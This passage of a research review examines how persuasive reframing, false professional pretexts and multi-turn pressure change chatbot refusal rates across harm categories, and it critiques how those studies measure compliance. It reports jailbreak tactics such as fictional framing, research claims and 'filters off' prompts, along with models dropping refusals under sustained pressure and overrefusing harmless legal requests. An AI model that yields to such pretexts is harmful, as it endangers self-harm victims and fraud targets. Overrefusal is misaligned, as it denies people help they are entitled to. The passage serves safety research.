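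The same two comparisons would be useful in an experiment across harm categories, but keeping the wording constant would be hard. In several of Meincke and colleagues' prompts requesting an insult, the user says they won't be offended. That reassurance makes no sense in a question about chemistry, so the drug prompts leave it out, and some mention an interest in science instead. With the control prompts for social proof, the model complied 90.4% of the time for the insult and 1.0% for the drug, and it is impossible to tell how much of that gap comes from the requests and how much from the sentences around them.

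## Experiments with conversations of several turns

Most tests of persuasive reframing send a model one message and score one answer. In ordinary use, someone who gets a refusal can argue with it, offer a new reason or ask for less. The model's refusal stays in the conversation, which might make the model more likely to keep refusing or might give the user something to argue against. A single prompt can't show whether the model would keep refusing after the user replies. It also can't test a technique that needs a real refusal, such as door-in-the-face. Zeng and colleagues wrote that technique as a single message, so the model had no chance to refuse anything first, and Jordan notes that it ranked near the bottom of their 40 techniques.

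### What single prompts miss

Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 5 show how much results can differ between single requests and whole conversations. In the conversations, another Claude model played users whose personas, aims and tactics Anthropic's policy experts had specified. Without a system prompt, Opus 5 gave a harmless response to 100% of single harmful requests about child safety, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of the conversations. For suicide and self-harm, the figures were 99.3% and 69%.

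These drops overstate the effect of pressure, because a conversation fails if any reply in it fails. If each reply had an independent 97% chance of being appropriate, a model would pass only 74% of ten-turn conversations. The "appropriate" rating probably also depends on more than refusal, since the faults that Anthropic's reviewers describe in the self-harm conversations include overlong replies and speculation about diagnoses. Each risk area has its own rubric, and Anthropic warns against comparing scores across areas, so the 86% and 69% don't show that models give in to pressure more easily on self-harm than on child safety.

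The reviewers' notes are more informative about persuasion than the scores. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a few conversations about influence operations in which the model correctly refused at first, then gave in to sustained social or authority pressure, often calling its earlier caution excessive. In some child safety conversations, the model was cautious at first but gave some help once the user offered a harmless reason. Anthropic doesn't give exact counts for either pattern.

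Users can sometimes change a model's behaviour without arguing. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 conversations in which a user with suicidal thoughts kept turning down suggestions of outside help. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped the suggestion after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations, while Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it through almost ten refusals on average. A test of only the first reply would not have shown this difference.

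Users can also split a harmful task into parts. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared stating a harmful objective in one query with spreading it over a simulated conversation, and the conversation led to much more harmful answers on all three models. Splitting isn't persuasive reframing, because it hides the aim instead of justifying it. But an attacking model that chooses its own tactics may combine the two, and then the success rate can't be used to tell which one worked.

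The effect of argument is easier to isolate when the number of turns is fixed. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) held five-turn conversations in Brazilian Portuguese with 13 models on 38 contested topics. A language model played users who agreed with a claim, disagreed with it or were undecided. In one version the users kept asking for the model's opinion, and in the other they argued their side and never asked. The median rate at which models sided with whichever view the user held was 50% when users asked and 79% when they argued. However, agreeing with an opinion is much less serious than granting a harmful request, which models may resist more firmly.

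When Jordan sent 7,664 benchmark prompts to Opus 5, the model wrote 790 refusals, and Anthropic's input filter blocked another 794 prompts before the model could answer. Jordan counted these blocks separately because nothing the user says earlier in a conversation can change them. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had no such blocks.

### Essays against scientific and historical consensus

Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs*, applied the same kind of simulated conversation to refusals. One model played a user who wanted an essay in support of a false claim, and a second model received the messages as an ordinary chat. Claude Opus 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B and xAI's Grok 4.20 each took both roles, so every model also faced a copy of itself. The number of conversations was

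3 persuading models × 3 target models × 6 topics × 10 repeats = 540

In the first of its five messages, the persuading model stated its view and asked for an essay with a clear thesis. It added a new argument in each of the next three messages. It was also instructed to ask for the same case in the voice of a fictional character if the target model refused two or three times. It came up with its other appeals itself, including comparisons with other AI systems and arguments that refusing was wrong. A judge model then read the whole conversation and counted it as a success if any of the five replies contained an essay arguing for the false claim, even if the target model later retracted it.

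| Topic | Grok as target, of 30 | Qwen as target, of 30 | Opus as target, of 30 | All targets, of 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creationism | 6 | 17 | 30 | 53 |
| Flat earth | 7 | 18 | 24 | 49 |
| Climate change denial | 1 | 8 | 22 | 31 |
| Racial differences in intelligence | 3 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| Vaccines as unsafe | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Holocaust denial | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A benchmark could reasonably file all six topics under misinformation, and the ones on race and the Holocaust under hate as well. These models would have a compliance rate of 57% if the benchmark represented misinformation by creationism and flat earth, but 6% if it used vaccines and Holocaust denial. That 51-point gap is wider than the gap of about 35 points between the highest and lowest of the ten categories in Mondal and colleagues' English results. Differences like these may partly explain the conflicting results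 for misinformation in earlier benchmarks.

Nogueira and colleagues report that every target model resisted the same three topics most. This is clear for Qwen but less so for Grok, which wrote three essays on racial intelligence and only one denying climate change. With 30 conversations per topic, such small counts can't reliably rank the topics.

A better persuader increased compliance only on some topics. When Opus replaced Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, as the persuader, the number of creationist essays that the target model, Qwen3.5-397B, wrote rose from three out of ten to nine, and the number of flat-earth essays rose from three to ten. The target wrote no essays on racial intelligence or Holocaust denial with either persuader.

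Models' resistance to persuasion probably comes from their training. As the target, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the requested essay in 78% to 95% of conversations, depending on the persuading model. When Opus was the persuader, it wrote an essay denying the Holocaust in seven out of ten conversations. A model's size mattered much less than its generation. The small Qwen3.5-4B complied at most 9 percentage points more often than the Qwen3.5 model with about 100 times as many parameters.

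### How much of the effect was persuasion

The experiment has no matched control, such as a user who repeats the request five times without arguments. The closest baseline is the first message, which already contains the user's view. After that message, 6% of conversations had produced an essay. The share rose to 22% after the second message, 26% after the third, and 29% by the end.

Five independent attempts with a 6% chance each would succeed at least once in 27% of conversations, close to the final figure. But two such attempts would succeed in only 12%, about half of what Nogueira and colleagues observed. The second message was therefore more likely to succeed than the first. It added a new argument, but it also repeated the request to a model that had usually just refused, and only a control could separate those two effects. Some refusals change without any argument, as they did when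 Jordan resent refused prompts.

Baselines also differed between topics. On creationism, 24% of conversations produced an essay after the first message and 59% by the end. Nearly all the first-message essays came from Opus, which wrote an essay in 17% of its first replies. Nogueira and colleagues' claim that these models refuse such requests when asked directly is therefore only partly true of Opus on creationism.

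Another doubt is that some of the successes may be due to the switch to fiction, though the timing suggests that most are not. If the persuading models followed their instructions, they introduced fiction no earlier than the third message, when about three quarters of the eventual successes had already happened. Grok rarely used fiction and was the least successful persuader, obtaining essays in 12% of its conversations, against 34% for Qwen and 41% for Opus. But it was already well behind after two messages, before any model was supposed to use fiction. This evidence is indirect, because Nogueira and colleagues don't report when each conversation turned to fiction.

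Some of the zeros are due to the persuader rather than the target model. As the persuader, Qwen did not ask for a Holocaust denial essay in its first message in any of the 29 conversations checked, and it asked for one on racial intelligence in only 13 of 30. The broad order of topics stays the same when Qwen's conversations as persuader are excluded. In the 60 remaining conversations per topic, the compliance counts are 34 for creationism, 30 for flat earth, 19 for climate denial, 7 for vaccines, 4 for racial intelligence and none for Holocaust denial. Grok and Opus requested the Holocaust denial essay at the start of about 55 of those conversations, so the target models did resist writing it.

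The low total of 11 essays on racial intelligence is harder to interpret, because it may partly reflect how seldom Qwen, the most successful persuader on this topic, asked for one. Qwen obtained seven essays. If all seven came from the 13 conversations in which it asked at the start, it succeeded in more than half of them. Opus asked in all 30 of its conversations and obtained four essays, while Grok obtained none.

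Qwen was also the judge, so it rated its own essays and the results of its own persuasion. In the opinion study, four judges agreed with one another 78% to 90% of the time, but they were classifying a different kind of conversation. The scoring rule, which counted fictional monologues and essays with disclaimers as successes, probably matters more for the comparison between topics. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a stricter judge would lower the rates for creationism, flat earth and climate denial more than the others, because the targets refused on the most resistant topics.

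Opus's responses show why the rule is debatable. In at least five conversations, it wrote a one-sided essay denying climate change but kept a note saying that the text was advocacy, even after the user repeatedly asked it to remove the note. This is compliance by the usual definition, since anyone can delete the note before posting the essay.

### What an earlier refusal does

A refusal that stays in the conversation might make the next one more likely. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (2025), five-turn attacks on six models succeeded in 54.7% of all conversations, but in only 6.64% of the 29% that began with a refusal. This implies a success rate of about 74% in the rest. The paper attributes the gap to the earlier refusal remaining in the conversation. But the requests a model refuses at once are presumably the ones it refuses most consistently, so they would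 probably fail more often even if the user started a new conversation each time.

Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment separates these explanations by giving the model the same request with and without an earlier refusal. One of its 60 small requests is to name the advertising agency that is most complacent about its known problems, and the larger version is to rank every agency. Each model received every small request ten times under each of four conditions: on its own, after the larger version, after a harmless question on the same topic, and after a large request on a different topic.

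| Model | Asked directly | After the larger version | Change in points | Change after an unrelated large request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | +36.5 | +16.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | +25.8 | +10.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 37.0% | +16.7 | −6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | +13.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 51.2% | +5.2 | −12.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 12.0% | −2.2 | −11.8 |
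| GPT-5.6 sol | 58.8% | 43.3% | −15.5 | −23.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 13.8% | −16.0 | −30.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 1.7% | −23.0 | −25.8 |

The last column comes from a repeat of the experiment, in which the rates for direct requests were within about two points of those in the table.

An earlier, unrelated refusal significantly lowered compliance on five models but raised it on Opus 5 and Opus 4.5. The models' size and general ability don't explain the difference. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied at similar rates when asked directly, yet the same technique more than doubled compliance on Opus 5 and almost eliminated it on Gemini.

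The results for all nine models show why Jordan prefers the direct request as the baseline. The harmless opening question lowered compliance on every model, by about 18 points on average. Against that lower baseline, door-in-the-face would seem to work on every model, including the three that complied significantly more often with a direct request. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, compliance after the larger request was 1.7%, one point higher than after the harmless question (0.7%) but 23 points lower than with a direct request.

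Opus 5's large gain is hard to interpret because the model fully refused the larger request only 57.5% of the time. In the other conversations, it often provided part of the ranking and then almost always answered the small request too. After a full refusal, it granted the small request 42.3% of the time. That figure can't be compared with the overall baseline of 29.3%, because these were mostly requests that it seldom answered when asked directly. When Jordan compared results on the same requests, the gain after a full refusal was still 27 to 34 points, depending on the weighting.

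Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with the reason it gave for refusing, which resembles the commitment principle. Opus 5 had mostly declined the small requests because it would be guessing. A model that refuses to declare an objective ranking for that reason can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself. But if it refuses to write a text because the text would do harm, the same reason applies to a shorter version. This explanation seems plausible, but none of the 60 requests clearly drew a refusal on moral grounds, so the experiment couldn't test it. The models on which the technique backfired don't appear to have recognised it, since none of the 5,400 replies that followed a larger request mentions a persuasion tactic.

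The experiment provides limited evidence about harm. Its requests all follow one template, and an opinion about an advertising agency is very different from fraud or violence. Jordan also selected the requests based on whether Opus 5 sometimes refused them, and other models may refuse them for other reasons.

### Instructions and explanations

Jordan also tried door-in-the-face on benchmark prompts that models refused only some of the time, in 399 combinations of model and prompt. The technique didn't significantly raise compliance on any of the six models. The largest rise was 4.0 points, on GPT-5 mini. On Opus 5, compliance fell by 13.3 points, but with only 30 prompts, the confidence interval runs from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 7.

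The 60 constructed requests were only for an opinion, whereas the benchmark prompts were mostly requests for operational content. Jordan had two models label each refused prompt by what a full answer would provide. Where the two labels matched, 91.7% of the prompts were requests for operational content.

In a comparison across six models, door-in-the-face lowered compliance by 11.7 points when the request was for operational content and raised it by 20.5 points when the request was for an explanation or an opinion. Each combination had only one attempt per condition. In a pooled analysis of 39 combinations involving explanations or opinions, the rise was only 6.4 points, which could be due to chance. The evidence that the technique fails for operational content is therefore stronger than the evidence that it works for explanations.

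Changing the request itself had a much larger effect. When Jordan asked for an explanation instead of operational content, models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten requests every time. If rewriting had made no difference, they would have answered only about 29 every time. Jordan ran no control that reworded a request while still asking for operational content, so part of the effect could come from the new wording.

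These rewrites are not persuasive reframing, because the user no longer asks for the same thing, even if the explanation contains much of what the user needed. The fictional monologues in the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues differ because they contain the argument the user wanted, and the user can remove the character and keep the text. Opus 4.8 drew this distinction in one of Anthropic's tests, where a user wanted software to infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity. The user first said the purpose was threat assessment, then marketing. The model refused, writing, "A new label on the same artifact isn't a new request."

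Evidence from an older model also suggests that refusal depends on the kind of output requested as well as the topic. In *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), GPT-4o tried to persuade someone in favour of harmful things in 59 of 100 cases. When the researchers reworded the requests to ask for direct help with the harmful act, it refused all of them. Jordan's distinction doesn't fully account for this result, because a persuasive message is also something a user can send. GPT-4o seems to have treated persuasive text more like an opinion than a set of instructions.

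Jordan doesn't sort the results by harm category, but they matter for comparing categories. If a benchmark's fraud requests mostly ask for scripts and its misinformation requests mostly ask for arguments, compliance may differ even if the model is equally cautious about both subjects. Rewriting the requests to make them persuasive can add to the difference. Suppose a model refuses every plain request in a category, and the program that writes the persuasive versions turns one in ten of them into a request for an explanation. If the model answers those as readily as it did in Jordan's test, and the judge scores each answer against the reworded request, measured compliance will rise by about ten percentage points even if the persuasion has no effect.

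## Tests of chatbots in single harm areas, and reported misuse

Journalists, campaign groups and some academic researchers test chatbots on one kind of harm at a time, often through the apps that the public uses. They tend to add only a few words saying that the request is for research, a novel or a school presentation, whereas laboratory studies may use a language model to write a whole paragraph of argument. Few of these tests include a control, but their methods are closer to what an ordinary user would try.

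### Self-harm, suicide and violence

Schoene and Canca (2025), in *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, tested six chatbot products with two scripts, one on self-harm and one on suicide. In each script, the user first asks how to hurt or kill themselves and later asks about the same subject for an academic purpose. The safeguards failed on self-harm in four products (the paid version of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and Claude) and on suicide in two (paid ChatGPT and Perplexity). According to the paper's introduction, five of the six products failed at least once, but its table of results shows four.

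The user never took back the intention stated at the start, and some products still answered only a few messages later. Most laboratory experiments, by contrast, send the plain request and the persuasive version in separate conversations, so the model has no record of the first when it answers the second. Paid ChatGPT refused again late in the suicide script, then continued once the user repeated that the question was academic.

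It is less clear how much the academic purpose contributed. Schoene and Canca did not test a control script without it, and Perplexity began giving general information about self-harm before the user mentioned an academic purpose. The researchers also set no fixed threshold for failure. They counted Claude as failing on self-harm, although they reported that it named no explicit methods and kept its answers general. If Claude had passed, three products would have failed on self-harm and two on suicide, a difference of only one. The user also asks a milder question when introducing the academic purpose in the self-harm script, but not in the suicide script.

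The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran a much larger test of ChatGPT, described in *Fake Friend* (2025). It used 60 prompts, 20 each on suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, and substance abuse. Researchers sent each prompt to GPT-4o 20 times through OpenAI's programming interface (API) and labelled the 1,200 answers by hand. They judged 53% of the answers harmful. The rate was 44% for suicide and self-harm, 66% for eating disorders and 50% for substance abuse.

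These figures are mostly baselines, because only one of the 60 prompts includes a reframing, a claim that the request is for a presentation. All 638 harmful answers came from 36 of the prompts, which got a harmful answer 89% of the time. The other 24 got no harmful answers in 20 attempts each. The rate for each theme therefore depends heavily on which 20 prompts the researchers wrote for it, and some of those were ordinary questions, such as which foods help with stress.

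CCDH added stated reasons for the requests in a second test. Researchers opened three accounts with a registered age of 13 and entered each account's 20 prompts in a conversation of up to two hours. When ChatGPT refused, they said the request was for a friend or for a presentation. CCDH reports that this easily got around the refusals, but doesn't count how often it worked. Associated Press reporters who reviewed more than three hours of the exchanges found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning before providing detailed plans, according to PBS News' *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025).

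In these conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 through the API. The API test made 20 attempts at each prompt, which should have given it the higher count. The reasons the researchers gave for their requests may explain the difference, but so may the earlier messages in each conversation. CCDH suggests that hidden instructions in the app could have made the model more compliant. A third test, in which the researchers repeated refused requests without giving a reason, would have helped to separate these explanations.

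CCDH repeated the test in October 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of 120 prompts and GPT-4o to 52, a difference that could well be due to chance. OpenAI replied that the test did not cover an update from early October. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), that update cut responses that fall short of the company's standard by 65% to 80%. That figure is for ChatGPT's responses to people in distress, so it is weak evidence about whether users can still get harmful answers by saying a request is for a school project.

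In a later test on violence, CCDH used prompts containing clues that the user was dangerous, including racist and antisemitic language, which is nearly the opposite of persuasion. Eight of the ten chatbots still helped in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, so a persuasive appeal could hardly have raised either rate. The test had no version without the clues, so it doesn't show whether they made the chatbots any more cautious.

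### Phishing messages aimed at older people

In 2025, Reuters reporters tested whether six chatbots would write phishing messages, which are fake messages that trick people into giving away money or personal details (reprinted in the insurance trade publication Carrier Management, 2025). Grok wrote a fraudulent charity appeal when asked. ChatGPT, Meta AI, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek mostly refused when the request made the fraud obvious, but all five complied after some coaxing or a claim that the messages were for research or a novel. In another test, four chatbots refused to write fake messages from banks or the tax authorities until the reporter mentioned research.

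The reporters don't say how many requests they made. They found that identical prompts could get opposite answers. Grok refused one request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new session. ChatGPT and Meta AI did the same with a request supposedly from a novelist, which Claude and Gemini refused every time. Gemini refused to help one journalist who claimed to be a phishing researcher, but on the same day it helped another who made a similar claim.

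This inconsistency matters because the testers often gave a reason only after a refusal. Suppose a chatbot grants a request 40% of the time whatever the user says. A tester who adds a reason after every refusal will see the chatbot comply after 40% of the refusals, and may credit the reason even though it had no effect. The same problem affects CCDH's conversations.

Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher who worked with Reuters, also ran a more systematic test. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 40 prompts to each of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for a total of 240. The prompts came in four groups of ten:

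- direct requests that made the fraud plain
- requests with a claim of university research behind them
- requests that left out any sign of fraud
- requests that told the model its safety filters were off

Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four models complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more groups. Each group had ten prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for a 70% compliance rate is about 40% to 89%.

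The sample prompts that Heiding and Lermen print ask for a different scam in each group, so a higher compliance rate for the research group than for the direct requests could come from the claim of research or from the kind of message. The prompts in the third group make no appeal and only leave out what would have given the model grounds to refuse. If a model complies with these as readily as with the research prompts, a fraudster does not need to persuade it.

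The project also tested the chatbots' emails on people, whereas most laboratory studies stop once a judge has scored the answer. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 of the emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 people clicked on a link. That is 11% of the volunteers and 4.5% of the emails. The 4.5% is the fairer figure to compare with the 5.8% rate that Reuters cites for test emails that companies send to their own staff. The reporters had picked the nine most convincing messages from several dozen, so a typical one would probably have drawn fewer clicks.

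In one Reuters test, ChatGPT, by then running on GPT-5, refused to write deceptive emails to older people, but a polite plea for help was enough to get it to write three fundraising emails for an invented charity. ChatGPT described the emails as ethical, so it may have treated the request as a different task from the one it had refused.

### False claims about health and the news

Vinay, Spitale and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, compared polite and impolite prompts with a neutral control. They asked four older OpenAI models to write social media posts as Sam, an invented character who likes to spread disinformation, on 11 topics such as vaccine safety, 5G and the flat earth. The neutral prompt was a plain request for a post, the polite one was worded courteously, and the impolite one included a statement that the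 user had no time to waste. The models wrote 19,800 posts, and two of the researchers checked each one, counting it as disinformation if anything in it was false or misleading.

| Model and its role in the system prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| davinci-002 (no role) | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 (no role) | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| GPT-3.5, "AI assistant" | 94% | 77% | 28% |
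| GPT-3.5, "helpful assistant" | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "AI assistant" | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4, "helpful assistant" | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On GPT-3.5 in the neutral role, politeness added 17 points and impoliteness subtracted 49. A study that tested only polite and impolite prompts would have found a 66-point gap and might have attributed all of it to politeness. Each tone had only one wording, and GPT-3.5 wrote the two variants when the researchers asked it for one that it would probably grant and one that it probably wouldn't. Other polite or impolite wordings could have had quite different effects.

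Changing the system prompt almost removed the effect of tone on GPT-3.5. The paper's methods section describes the model's new role as only a helpful assistant, but its results section describes an assistant to researchers who combat disinformation. If the second description is right, the system prompt supplied a legitimate purpose, which raised compliance with rude requests from 28% to 94%. This would be a much larger effect of persuasion than the one the researchers set out to measure.

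GPT-4 wrote the posts almost every time, so no appeal could have raised its rate by much. However, every prompt included Sam's character, so the neutral version was not quite a plain request. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* also found broad compliance, without any adversarial prompting.

NewsGuard, a company that catalogues false claims online, regularly audits chatbots with claims from the news. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds of prompt it uses. One asks neutrally about the claim, another assumes that it is true, and the third comes from a user who wants to spread it. In its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, NewsGuard defends the last two by saying that some real users look for confirmation of what they already believe and others produce propaganda.

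NewsGuard (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time on average, up from 18% a year earlier. In January 2026 the rate for 11 chatbots was just over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). These averages combine the three kinds of prompt, so they don't show whether a chatbot is safe for someone who just wants to check a fact. A chatbot that failed only on malicious prompts would be safe for that person, but it could score the same as one that failed equally often on all three.

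An audit tested Le Chat, the chatbot of the French company Mistral, with ten false claims about the Iran war. Developments Today's *Prompt framing still breaks AI reliability* reports that Le Chat did far worse with leading and malicious prompts than with neutral ones. This result is only partly about persuasion, because the prompts also differ in what they request. With a neutral prompt, the user wants a fact, which the model can get right without refusing anything. With a malicious prompt, the user wants text to publish and makes no appeal that would make compliance seem right. The leading prompts are closer to persuasion, since they present the false claim as settled.

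### Copyrighted text

Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Profiling LLM's Copyright Infringement Risks under Adversarial Persuasive Prompting*, used laboratory methods to study one harm area, copyright infringement. They rewrote requests for copyrighted text with logical appeals, emotional framing and techniques for gaining compliance, then tested them on models including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They concluded that persuasion increased the risk that a model would reproduce protected text. They also used a filter meant to remove rewrites that changed the original intention, such as by softening the request.

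In copyright tests, unlike those in the other areas, a model may comply and still fail, because it can reproduce only passages it has memorised. A low rate could mean that persuasion failed or that the model hadn't memorised the book. However, researchers can compare an answer with the original text instead of relying entirely on a judge's opinion. This is useful because copyright was the category in which Zhang's rewording of a judge's instructions changed the scores most. *Copyright Detective* (2026), a later tool for investigating such risks, combines persuasive prompts with tests of recall and measures of similarity to the source.

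### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The percentages from these tests don't show whether models protect one subject better than another, because each is a share of something different.

| Source | Reported rate | What it is a share of | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schoene and Canca | 67% for self-harm, 33% for suicide | Products that failed during a scripted conversation | None |
| CCDH, API test | 53% | Single answers that could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour | None; mostly plain requests |
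| CCDH, teenage accounts | 75% | Prompts that led to a harmful answer in a long conversation | None |
| Heiding and Lermen | At least 70% on four models | Prompts in each model's weakest group | Direct requests, apparently for other scams |
| Vinay and colleagues | 28% to 100% | Posts with any false or misleading content | Neutral wording |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Over 28% | Answers that repeated a false claim | Neutral questions, pooled with the rest |

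The same answers can produce different rates depending on the unit counted. In CCDH's API test, 53% of answers were harmful, but 60% of prompts produced at least one harmful answer. Studies also use different thresholds. Vinay and colleagues count a post as disinformation if it contains even one wrong sentence, whereas Heiding and Lermen's judge disregards vague or theoretical answers.

The choice of product may matter more than either. Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026) made 420 multi-step attempts in English and French, covering six of the seven kinds of harm in a Canadian bill. The rate of harmful answers ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system to about two thirds on the most permissive. CCDH's first test covered only ChatGPT, and the phishing tests covered six products. If researchers had tested self-harm on the most resistant of the audited systems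 and fraud on the most permissive, safeguards against self-harm would look far stronger, even if each system treated the two subjects alike.

News outlets and campaign groups also have more reason to report a chatbot's failures than its refusals, which are less newsworthy. Their tests are good evidence that very little effort can make a chatbot fail, but much weaker evidence of how often this happens.

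### Reported misuse

Companies' own reports describe people who meant harm. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers an operation that the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were carrying out defensive tests. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the attack targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the work.

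The pretext suited the request because security firms do probe their clients' systems with permission, and the individual steps can look the same as those of an attack. A user with a false identity is therefore asking for something a legitimate user might also ask for, and the model cannot directly check who is typing.

The case shows that a false professional role can accompany serious misuse, but it doesn't measure persuasion, because there is no record of what Claude would have done for the same operators without the story. A company can also report only the misuse it detects, so the count omits pretexts that failed and those that nobody noticed. More cases have followed. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malicious software, lists 37 group labels under Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, compared with one under the espionage report.

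Some criminals seem to get help from chatbots with little or no persuasion. Reuters interviewed three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In the account reprinted by Carrier Management, they said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate, play roles and write believable replies to victims' questions. A request to translate a friendly message doesn't look like fraud, so a chatbot would have no obvious reason to refuse it.

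## Why some categories give way more than others

Language models might help with fraud more readily than with hate speech simply because a scammer can hide the purpose of a request, whereas someone who wants a racist leaflet has to ask for racist text. Researchers have proposed other explanations, including vague safety rules and the way models represent harm internally. Several explanations could be true at once, and hardly any experiments have tested one separately for each harm category.

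### How clearly the rules define the harm

Zeng and colleagues suggested that GPT-3.5 resists requests involving hate and violence because the guidelines for them are clearer, and that fraud and illegal activity are hard to cover in safety training because they are subtle and vague. Both explanations were guesses that they didn't test.

GPT-3.5 refused every plain request in the scan, including those about fraud, so its training had covered fraud well enough for it to refuse direct requests. Vagueness, if it matters at all, probably matters only once a rewrite has moved the request away from the examples the model learned from.

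A proper test would vary only how precisely the category is defined. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same fraud requests, labelling them by a precise written rule for one copy and by raters' own ideas of fraud for the other. They could then compare how much persuasion raises each copy's compliance. An easier test would be to check whether persuasion works best in the categories where people disagree most about what a model should refuse. Nobody seems to have run either test.

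*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It tested 20 models on 115 tasks, each written by GPT-5.4 in a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version, and counted a task as safe only if a model's answers to all three versions were safe. The models did best on hate and harassment and on physical harm and weapons, as the explanation predicts. They did worse on privacy and hazardous substances, with fraud in between. The exact order is uncertain because the seven subjects average only 16 tasks each. But vague rules are an unlikely reason for the poor result on hazardous substances, because poisons and toxic chemicals are at least as easy to define as harassment, and governments publish lists of them.

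### Whether the request could be legitimate

People also often have good reasons to ask about both privacy and hazardous substances. A nurse may need to know about poisons, for example, while no job requires insulting a particular colleague. If models are more likely to comply when a reason is believable, a claimed profession or purpose should raise compliance most for dual-use requests.

*Blind Refusal* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It covers more than 23,000 responses to requests for help getting around a rule. Some of the rules were unjust, absurd, or otherwise defective in a way that gave the user a good reason to evade them. The control cases used rules that deserved to be followed.

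| What the help required | Rule without a defect | Rule with a defect | Rise in points | Share of possible gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous knowledge | 7.1% | 40.4% | 33.3 | 36% |
| Dangerous knowledge | 2.8% | 12.0% | 9.2 | 9% |

A good reason made much less difference when the answer itself would be dangerous. This goes against the simplest version of the explanation, because dangerous knowledge often has legitimate uses too. Models may weigh the reason against the possible damage. But the result doesn't directly measure persuasion, because the reason came from the facts about the rule, whereas a persuasive user may be lying about their job.

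Claiming a profession can also make models refuse more. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful, 200 in each of five topics. Three of the models refused significantly more often when the user first claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel to a national supreme court. The fourth, Qwen3 8B, refused almost nothing with or without the claim.

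The size of the effect depended on the topic. For requests in French, the supreme court claim raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusals by 47 points for sexual topics, from 9% to 56%, but by only 23 to 27 points for the other four topics. On Apertus 8B, refusals rose most for violence. So the ranking of topics changed with the model, as in most of the comparisons of persuasion.

The claim failed even when it was plausible. Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract information from real criminal judgments, which is ordinary work for a court lawyer. Adding the claim raised Llama's refusal rate in English from 18.8% to 69.0%. They cite a similar result from cybersecurity, where David Campbell and colleagues found that explicitly stating authorisation made models refuse more often.

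The same Llama model complied with nearly every malware request when Mondal and colleagues used misrepresentation. In that experiment a language model rewrote the whole request, whereas Kucherenko and colleagues only added a claim before the request, so the rewriting may have mattered more than the false role. However, all the requests in the legal study were harmless, so it can't show how the same claims would affect compliance with harmful ones.

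Changing the stated purpose of a request had little effect in *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026), which tested eight models. When the purpose changed from misleading people to improving a document, the refusal rate fell from 44.2% to 41%. This comparison used only 13 requests, and the confidence interval runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8. The models responded more when the request changed from asking for help with an action to asking whether the action was acceptable.

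### Openly harmful words and sentence form

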